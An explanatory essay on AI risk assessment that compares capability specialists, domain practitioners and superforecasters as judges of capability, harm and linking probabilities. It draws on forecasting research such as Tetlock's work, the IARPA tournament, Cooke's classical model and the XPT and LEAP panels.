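# Who should judge AI capability and who should judge harm: specialists, practitioners and forecasters in AI risk assessment

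## The two judgments in an AI risk estimate

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause or worsen some harm, and how bad that harm would be. AI developers, government institutes and outside auditors all do it, and lawmakers increasingly expect it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on the largest developers to assess severe risks, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such rules leave the method largely undefined. One question this leaves open is who should supply the estimates.

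The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Human experts score 31% on it, according to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 AI models, ranging from 48.3% to 61%, with Beam itself scoring highest. All 13 models therefore beat the experts, at least on written questions, but someone still has to judge how that affects the chance of an epidemic.

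Getting from the score to the answer takes three estimates. A *capability judgment* is an estimate of what an AI system can do, or of when AI systems will be able to do it, such as whether skill on written questions carries over to helping someone with laboratory work. A *harm judgment* is an estimate of how much damage follows once something has gone wrong, which here means how many people die if an engineered virus gets out. A *linking judgment* is an estimate of how much the capability changes the chance that the harm happens. It depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, whether lack of knowledge was what stopped them, and whether they would still fail for lack of materials or practical skill.

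The linking judgment is easy to skip. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that this measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in engineering terms, saying that people keep treating a capability score as the output of a risk model when it is an input.

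### Putting the estimates together

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers break a disaster into steps and estimate each step separately. Their simplified version for AI has three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

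Multiplying the result by the size of the harm gives the expected harm, which is the average loss if the same year were repeated many times.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that some AI system will be able to coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If it can, there is a 2% chance in a given year that someone uses it to try. If someone tries, there is a 10% chance of an epidemic. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of an epidemic each year. If the epidemic would kill 200,000 people, the expected harm is 200 deaths a year.

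Some of those 200 deaths would have happened without the AI system, because some people would have tried anyway. If the yearly chance of an attempt without AI help is 1%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 5%, the chance of a successful attempt is 0.05% a year. Counting only the half of imagined futures in which the capability exists, 50 of the 200 expected deaths would have happened anyway, and the AI system adds 150. The linking judgment is used in this subtraction, which requires two estimates of the same world, one with the capability and one without.

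The estimate without the capability is usually called baseline risk, but the term's meaning varies between studies. Murray and colleagues mean the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The baseline here is the lower figure, which experts gave before they were asked to assume any particular capability, so it may already include some AI help.

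In the invented example, the larger uncertainty is in the 2% and the 200,000, either of which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A test confirming that the capability exists would only double the expected deaths, to 400, by raising the first factor from 50% to its maximum of 100%. For roughly this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose from bands instead of giving point estimates. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, and the lowest is for chances below one in a trillion.

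Murray and colleagues divide the estimate differently. They multiply how often someone starts the chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the damage if it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. This suits computer crime, where attempts are constant and an AI system may raise the risk more by increasing the number of attempts than by improving any single one.

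Both versions are complicated by the fact that their steps depend on one another, which matters a good deal for who should judge. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the likelihood of one step can affect later ones in ways that go beyond the order of events. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an AI model that is good at writing malicious software, which is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. Most current risk models still assume independence. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from ten pairs in a risk model with five parameters to forty-five in one with ten. Someone who estimates the chance of misuse "given that the capability exists" therefore needs a fairly exact picture of that capability, which may have to come from someone else's assessment.

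### Three groups who could judge

The obvious candidates are capability specialists and domain practitioners. *Capability specialists* build, test or forecast AI systems. *Domain practitioners*, such as virologists, security professionals and clinicians, work in the field where the harm would occur. If the choice were only between these two groups, we could largely settle it by asking which facts each estimate depends on.

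*Generalist forecasters* complicate this. They are people chosen for a record of accurate predictions across many subjects, and the top performers go by the name of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute invited 22 of them to its epidemic survey on the strength of their results in geopolitical tournaments, alongside 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The argument for asking them has little to do with what they know about viruses or neural networks. It rests on a separate skill, turning patchy evidence into a sensible probability, which a person can apparently have without the subject knowledge, and which a professor may lack. (Researchers have also begun to use language models as stand-in experts, which raises the awkward prospect of AI systems estimating the risk from AI systems.)

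Should the same people estimate both what an AI system can do and how much damage would follow? If not, who should connect the two estimates? Knowledge of the subject and skill with probabilities are both qualifications for this work. Skill with probabilities needs some explanation because people often confuse three different things.

### Calibration, accuracy and knowledge

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many statements a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them turn out true (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976). The person is overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. A single forecast can't show overconfidence or underconfidence, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

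Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened, and the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the gap, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The older form of the score adds up the gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the figure on yes-or-no questions.)

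Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to look bold, her expected score is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse, and no other answer beats 70%. This is why tournaments use the score. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) draws on a tournament in which experts gave probabilities on 166 geopolitical questions, knowing in advance that the organisers would score them this way.

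Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, answer the same ten questions, and three of the ten events happen. Ruth says 30% every time. Omar says 90% for the three events that happen and 10% for the seven that don't. Ruth's calibration is perfect, because 30% of the events happened. Omar's is slightly off, because the events he called 90% likely happened every time. Yet Omar has the better Brier score, 0.01 against Ruth's 0.21, and his forecasts are more useful to anyone making a decision.

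A formula that Lichtenstein and colleagues take from Allan Murphy's work on weather forecasts shows what separates them. The Brier score equals *uncertainty* plus *miscalibration* minus *resolution*:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + average of (r − c_r)² − average of (c_r − c)²

Here c is the share of all the events that happened, r is a stated probability, and c_r is the share that happened among the events given that probability. The first term, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone. The second is 0 for Ruth and 0.01 for Omar. The third measures how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't. It is 0 for Ruth, who gave every event the same probability, and 0.21 for Omar. Always quoting the historical average is therefore a safe way to be well calibrated, but it gives people no information beyond that average.

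Knowledge of the subject ought to help with the sorting, but whether it helps with calibration is less clear. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves and were no better calibrated in their own field than outside it. These were students answering quiz questions, so the result is limited evidence about expert judgment. But Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found something similar among people with expertise in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall and surer of their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts were. People who rely on an expert's estimate therefore can't use the expert's confidence to spot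 the mistakes.

### What a track record can show

Checking calibration takes many outcomes, which weather forecasters have. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite United States Weather Bureau data from 1967–68 covering more than 16,800 rain forecasts for the period just ahead. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points. With fewer outcomes, the check quickly becomes weaker. The same review describes a simulated forecaster who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, her chance of looking perfectly calibrated can be as high as one in two.

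Catastrophes are so rare that there are almost none to check estimates against. The two figures from the epidemic survey were 0.3% and 1.5% a year. Ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of about 97% under the lower figure and 86% under the higher one, so a quiet decade would do little to show which is right. The Brier score doesn't help, because both forecasts score almost zero after a year without an epidemic. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood insurance, where modellers can test their predictions against flood records. The AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor.

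People's estimates of tiny probabilities are also unstable, and can change just because someone asks about them. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about following up its tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute describes people who treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks them about it, and then give it far too much weight.

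The three judgments therefore differ in how easily they can be checked. A test can settle a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do within months. Common harms leave records, although Jackson and colleagues find those in computer security patchy. A linking judgment about a catastrophe may never be tested, so assessing it means relying on the forecaster's good record on other questions.

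### Split the work or keep it together

The case for splitting the estimate is that people should judge what they know. A virologist has no special insight into what next year's models will do, and an AI researcher may not know how often a competent laboratory fails to grow a virus. Some studies already match questions to expertise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 surveyed experts declared their expertise across 24 kinds of AI risk and, except when stating their overall concern, rated only the kinds they knew about. Smaller questions are also easier to answer well. Murray and colleagues note that a single broad estimate often makes an expert consider several factors at once, with some loss of accuracy. Splitting also makes it easier to see which factor is responsible when two assessments differ.

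The case against dividing the work is that neither profession alone can judge how capability leads to harm. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given programming task were the hardest its AI system could solve. Answering requires a sense of what success on that task implies about the system's other abilities, and of how criminals work and where they get stuck. Wisakanto and colleagues find that judgments are most subjective at this step, between what a system can do and the harm that reaches society. If separate groups each estimate a part, they may imagine different systems and attackers, and the product of their numbers may not correspond to any situation that could arise. Murray and colleagues therefore look for people with expertise in both AI and the field at risk. Participants in Jackson and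 colleagues' workshop thought such people were necessary for a meaningful estimate but very rare. They also considered superforecasters as a partial substitute, but it is not yet known whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability adds to one step of a cyberattack.

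## How generalists and specialists have done in politics, intelligence and medicine

The case for asking generalist forecasters rests mostly on one book about political experts and one tournament that United States intelligence agencies paid for. Neither compared superforecasters with specialists directly, though people cite both as evidence that talented outsiders beat specialists. Later studies that come closer to a direct comparison have found much smaller differences.

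### Twenty years of expert predictions

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017) reports a 20-year study of 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. Tetlock, a psychologist, had collected more than 82,000 predictions by the time the study ended in 2003, according to WNYC Studios' radio interview *The Guessing Game*. Questions typically offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

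*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, summarizes the book's main results. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, yet their forecasts barely beat giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than a simple rule that the recent past would continue, and far worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Neither years of experience nor answering questions in their own field made a difference to their accuracy. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who forecast very poorly, though people who quote the book tend to leave that out.

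Style of thinking mattered more than subject knowledge. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms "foxes" for people who draw on many ideas and "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea everywhere. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, against less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes also did better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse. These two effects may cancel out, which would explain why subject knowledge made no difference on average.

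The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chance. The answer options helped random guessers by leaving out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Tetlock later complained that people exaggerate how badly the experts did. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) returns to predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is weak evidence that the value of knowledge depends on the question.

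The book could not test selected forecasters because nobody had selected any yet. Its "dilettantes" were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own area. Gavin Leech points this out in the discussion under Leech and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence by the research consultancy Arb.

One of Tetlock's side experiments matters for AI risk models, which break a disaster into steps. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, he asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then had them put probabilities on detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results and economic downturns. Those probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs'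 level. Murray and colleagues expect experts to answer narrow questions better than broad ones, but narrow questions can also inflate the total probability, perhaps because each detailed story sounds plausible on its own.

### The tournament and the 30% claim

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed to recruit forecasters and combine their estimates, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The agencies chose the questions, which ranged from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe.

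The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes the win to training people to use base rates and resist common biases, putting them in teams, and giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters' predictions. Each season the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together. Its best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

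Selecting people this way seems to work. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used the tournament's data to compare small groups of top forecasters with groups three times as large. The small groups were more accurate, both when people stated probabilities directly and when they traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the probability. However, the study compared forecasters only with other forecasters.

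The claim that top forecasters beat intelligence analysts started with a November 2013 Washington Post column. David Ignatius wrote that the forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", who could read intercepted communications. People usually cite an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues as evidence. The paper compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where analysts traded in points instead of money. Over 139 questions, the project's best method had an average error score of about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

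That best method, All Surveys Logit, was not a group of superforecasters. It drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The algorithm took recent forecasts from some of them, gave more weight to people with better records, relevant expertise and better psychological test results, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The last step, called extremising, often uses this formula:

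t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original probability, t is the new one, and a is a number above 1 fitted to past data. With a = 2.2, a forecast of 70% becomes 87%. This adjustment can help when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, because the average of many cautious forecasts is too cautious in that case.

The analysts' market had no such treatment, so the 34.7% reflects both the forecasters' skill and the way their forecasts were combined. Leech and Yagudin looked for a fairer comparison in the same study. In a later essay, IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), they report that when both groups used prediction markets, the outsiders' advantage was 10% and not statistically significant. The plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked All Surveys Logit as the best of many methods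 after the results were in, although they said several others came within 2% of it.

It is unclear whether the analysts were acting as specialists. In the discussion under Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl asks whether the traders were answering questions within their own fields or outside them, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, largely conceded the point. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wrote that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts' market, and that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. As indirect evidence, they pointed out that superforecasters trading in their own market the following year did about as well as All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the analysts the year before. This argument is reasonable,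 but it combines results from two years with different questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equal. They also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his 30% may have come from somewhere else. Atanasov and colleagues still cite Goldstein's paper as evidence that superforecasters beat analysts who had classified information.

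### How good were the analysts?

Intelligence analysts may be better forecasters than the story suggests. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from one intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. The analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts had been overconfident. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

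Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions. Tetlock chose the questions for his experts, while the analysts forecast whatever their reports required, and no outsider answered the analysts' questions. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that had ambiguous outcomes or used vague words such as "could". Counting the vague ones as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good.

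Written reports without numbers are much harder to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had readers turn the wording of intelligence reports into probabilities, and found the classified prediction market more accurate than the reports. In a reply, Mandel (2019), *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the market's traders had volunteered and might be the analysts who were good at forecasting. The reports' scores also depended on the readers' own skill. Readers who forecast well themselves also extracted accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, though among only five readers.

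### What the review of forecasters and experts concluded

Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts and thought poorly of most of them. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In an unpublished extension covering 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the experts. People who were both disease experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had all chosen to take part in forecasting, so the result may understate forecasters' advantage over ordinary experts.

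Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, which makes the modest conclusion more credible. He and Leech also gave a 40% probability that expertise could matter much more in complex subjects such as machine learning.

Research in another field gives some support for selecting forecasters. *Predicting Experimental Results* compared academic experts with non-experts at predicting the results of experiments. The experts did better as a group, except at ranking the treatments from best to worst, but those with more citations, higher academic rank or relevant experience were not more accurate. The researchers then used measures of effort, confidence and early accuracy to select the best non-experts, who beat the experts on predictions that had not been used to select them.

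Forecasters have beaten experts in some cases and done worse in others. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But on 18 February 2022, days before the battle of Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city, while American intelligence had been warning of an invasion since December. Leech and Yagudin give both examples in an essay, and tentatively estimate that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability. People with both subject expertise and forecasting skill did best at predicting disease, which is an argument for training the experts who take part in an AI risk assessment.

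### Weather forecasters and physicians

Specialists in weather forecasting and medicine have differed widely in how well their probability estimates matched outcomes. Murphy and Winkler (1977) examined nearly 25,000 rain forecasts that weather forecasters in Chicago made over four years, and found them well calibrated across the whole probability scale. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians to estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who came in with a cough, and checked the estimates against chest X-rays. Only about one in five of the patients given a nearly 90% chance of pneumonia had it.

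Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment for much of his career, while Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of people such as fire commanders. Together they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out when each of them was right. They concluded that experience produces trustworthy intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to have patterns, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them.

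A weather forecaster states a probability and finds out the next day whether it rained. When a physician prescribes an antibiotic for suspected pneumonia and the patient gets better, neither of them learns whether it was pneumonia. Mandel and Barnes similarly remark that physicians whose patients recover are unlikely to question their forecasts. The physicians' high estimates may also reflect caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. That would make the estimates less foolish, but using them as probabilities in a risk model would still give the wrong answer.

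Intelligence analysts fit this account less well. Their agencies seldom check the accuracy of their forecasts, yet the analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were well calibrated. Having to state probabilities and defend them to colleagues may have partly substituted for feedback, or many of the questions may have been easy.

Kahneman and Klein apply their conditions to tasks rather than whole professions, so a person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. Likewise, a person may be expert at only some of the three judgments in an AI risk estimate.

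Capability judgments have the best feedback, since tests can settle them within months. But ordinary work in AI doesn't require anyone to write down a probability and check it later. The environment is also only partly regular, because a trend in test scores can hold for years until a new training method breaks it. How well capability specialists have used this feedback has to be judged from the record on AI progress.

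Whether experience gives someone a basis for judging harm depends on the harm. Someone who responds to computer break-ins sees the damage from dozens of them, and a hospital pharmacist sees what happens after a wrong dose. A virologist learns within days whether a culture has grown, which gives her a basis for expertise in how laboratory work fails. But she has never seen an engineered virus spread, so her estimate of how many people one would kill has no such basis.

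Experience is least reliable for judgments that link AI capability to harm. When an attack happens, investigators may never learn whether AI help made the difference, and when no attack happens, nobody can tell whether one nearly did. Attackers also change their methods as defences change, so old patterns may stop holding. A controlled trial can give feedback on one part of the judgment, such as whether beginners do better at a laboratory task with an AI system to help them. For the rest, a specialist's experience gives little reason to trust their estimate, and neither does a superforecaster's record, which comes mostly from questions that resolved within months.

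### Weighting experts by a test

When the outcomes of interest are unavailable, an assessor can still test experts on related questions and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft. Each expert answers the questions that matter and perhaps ten or twenty test questions from the same field, to which the assessor knows the answers but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

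If those percentages are right, then over 20 questions the truth should fall below the low value once, between low and middle nine times, between middle and high nine times, and above the high value once. An expert whose answers land exactly like that gets the top calibration score of 1. Now take an invented expert whose ranges are too narrow, so that the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke measures the mismatch as

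I = sum of s × ln(s / p)

where s is the observed share in each of the four bands and p is the expected share. In this case I is about 0.31. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 12.4, and a standard statistical test (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) puts the probability of a mismatch at least that large, for a well-calibrated expert, at about 0.006. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

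The method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. Information scores vary much less between experts than calibration scores do, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. In practice, one or two experts often get most of the weight.

Cooke and Goossens (2008) gathered 45 studies that had used the method and reported that it usually beat a plain average of the experts. Robert Clemen objected in the same year that they had set the weights and judged the result on the same test questions, which makes any method look better than it is. He left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Across 14 studies he found no significant advantage. Cooke replied that this procedure is also unfair, because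 removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that same question.

Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a larger check on 33 newer studies, setting the experts' weights on 80% of the test questions and judging the result on the rest. Weighting by performance beat the plain average in 26 of the 33. It did better because its ranges were roughly twice as informative, although its calibration score was only about three-quarters of the plain average's. Someone planning for a catastrophe might prefer the plain average's wider ranges.

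Even this check shows only whether people who do well on some test questions also do well on others. It can't show whether they will do well on the question the assessor cares about, and the test questions differ most from that question when it calls for a linking judgment. An assessor could test virologists on how often laboratories fail to grow a virus, because records exist, but not on how much AI help raises the chance of an epidemic, because there are no past cases with known answers.

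## Who forecast AI progress more accurately

By the end of 2026, enough forecasts of AI progress had resolved to compare AI specialists with generalists. The specialists were somewhat more accurate, mainly because they expected faster progress, though nearly everyone underestimated it.

### The 2022 tournament

The fullest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About 30 of the experts counted as AI specialists. The other experts worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk, or studied existential risk in general.

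Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each mixed team read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could not score forecasts about the year 2100 in time to pay for them, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

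By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened. For AI there were four outcomes, three of them scores on standard tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
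| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but their forecasts were still poor. On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

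### Four results that may count as one

The experts gave each of these results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, these factors could be multiplied together, and the evidence would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. A person who began undecided between the two groups would then be more than 98% sure that the experts had the better picture.

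But the outcomes aren't independent. Much the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so a group that expected fast progress would beat a group that expected slow progress on every question. If we treat the results as a single event, the evidence is only about 3 to 1, and the undecided person should end up about 75% sure.

Even so, the experts may just have been more enthusiastic about their field, not more knowledgeable, and the climate questions give some reason to suspect this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters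 did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

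### What simple extrapolation got right

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

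This weakens the case for paying experts to forecast capabilities, but it doesn't make them useless. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the four AI questions. Someone also has to choose the measure and starting date for a trend line, and notice when the trend has broken.

Generalists may have particular trouble forecasting AI progress. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened, and then adjust it. This works when next year will probably resemble previous years. Before 2022, computers had made little headway on olympiad problems, so 2.3% was a sensible forecast by this method. Following the trend has a similar weakness, because AI progress sometimes speeds up. An AI specialist who knows which methods researchers have just started to try might anticipate the speed-up.

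### The monthly panel

Since June 2025 the institute has collected forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

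The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and policy researchers, so many of them are not strictly capability specialists. So far this seems to make little difference to their forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups in *Introducing LEAP*, 32 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 20. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts usually expected more progress.

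Several of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had together solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but five problems is still well above the 2026 forecast, which amounts to about two.

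The same thing happened the following spring, before the survey had closed. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80% success were 1.5 hours long. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the median expert's year-end forecast.

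### A prize problem and the base rate

The panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems illustrate the use of base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

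People who gave low probabilities often pointed out that only one solution had appeared in the 25 years since the prize began. That is about 4% a year for any solution, with or without AI. People who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They cited the olympiad result and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a team there was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes.

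*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November. The high forecasters were right about which problem would be solved but wrong about which company would solve it. Some of the low forecasts may still score well on a technicality, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, a delay many low forecasters had relied on. But the 10% figure badly misled anyone who took it as a measure of what AI would be able to do.

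Since the medians were so similar, this disagreement was within each group rather than between the two, and choosing experts over superforecasters would have made no difference to the forecast.

### Superforecasters catch up

Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. LEAP's first survey asked respondents to predict where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares people's answers to that survey with their answers nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

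On one question the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They predicted that AI systems would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030. By December 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

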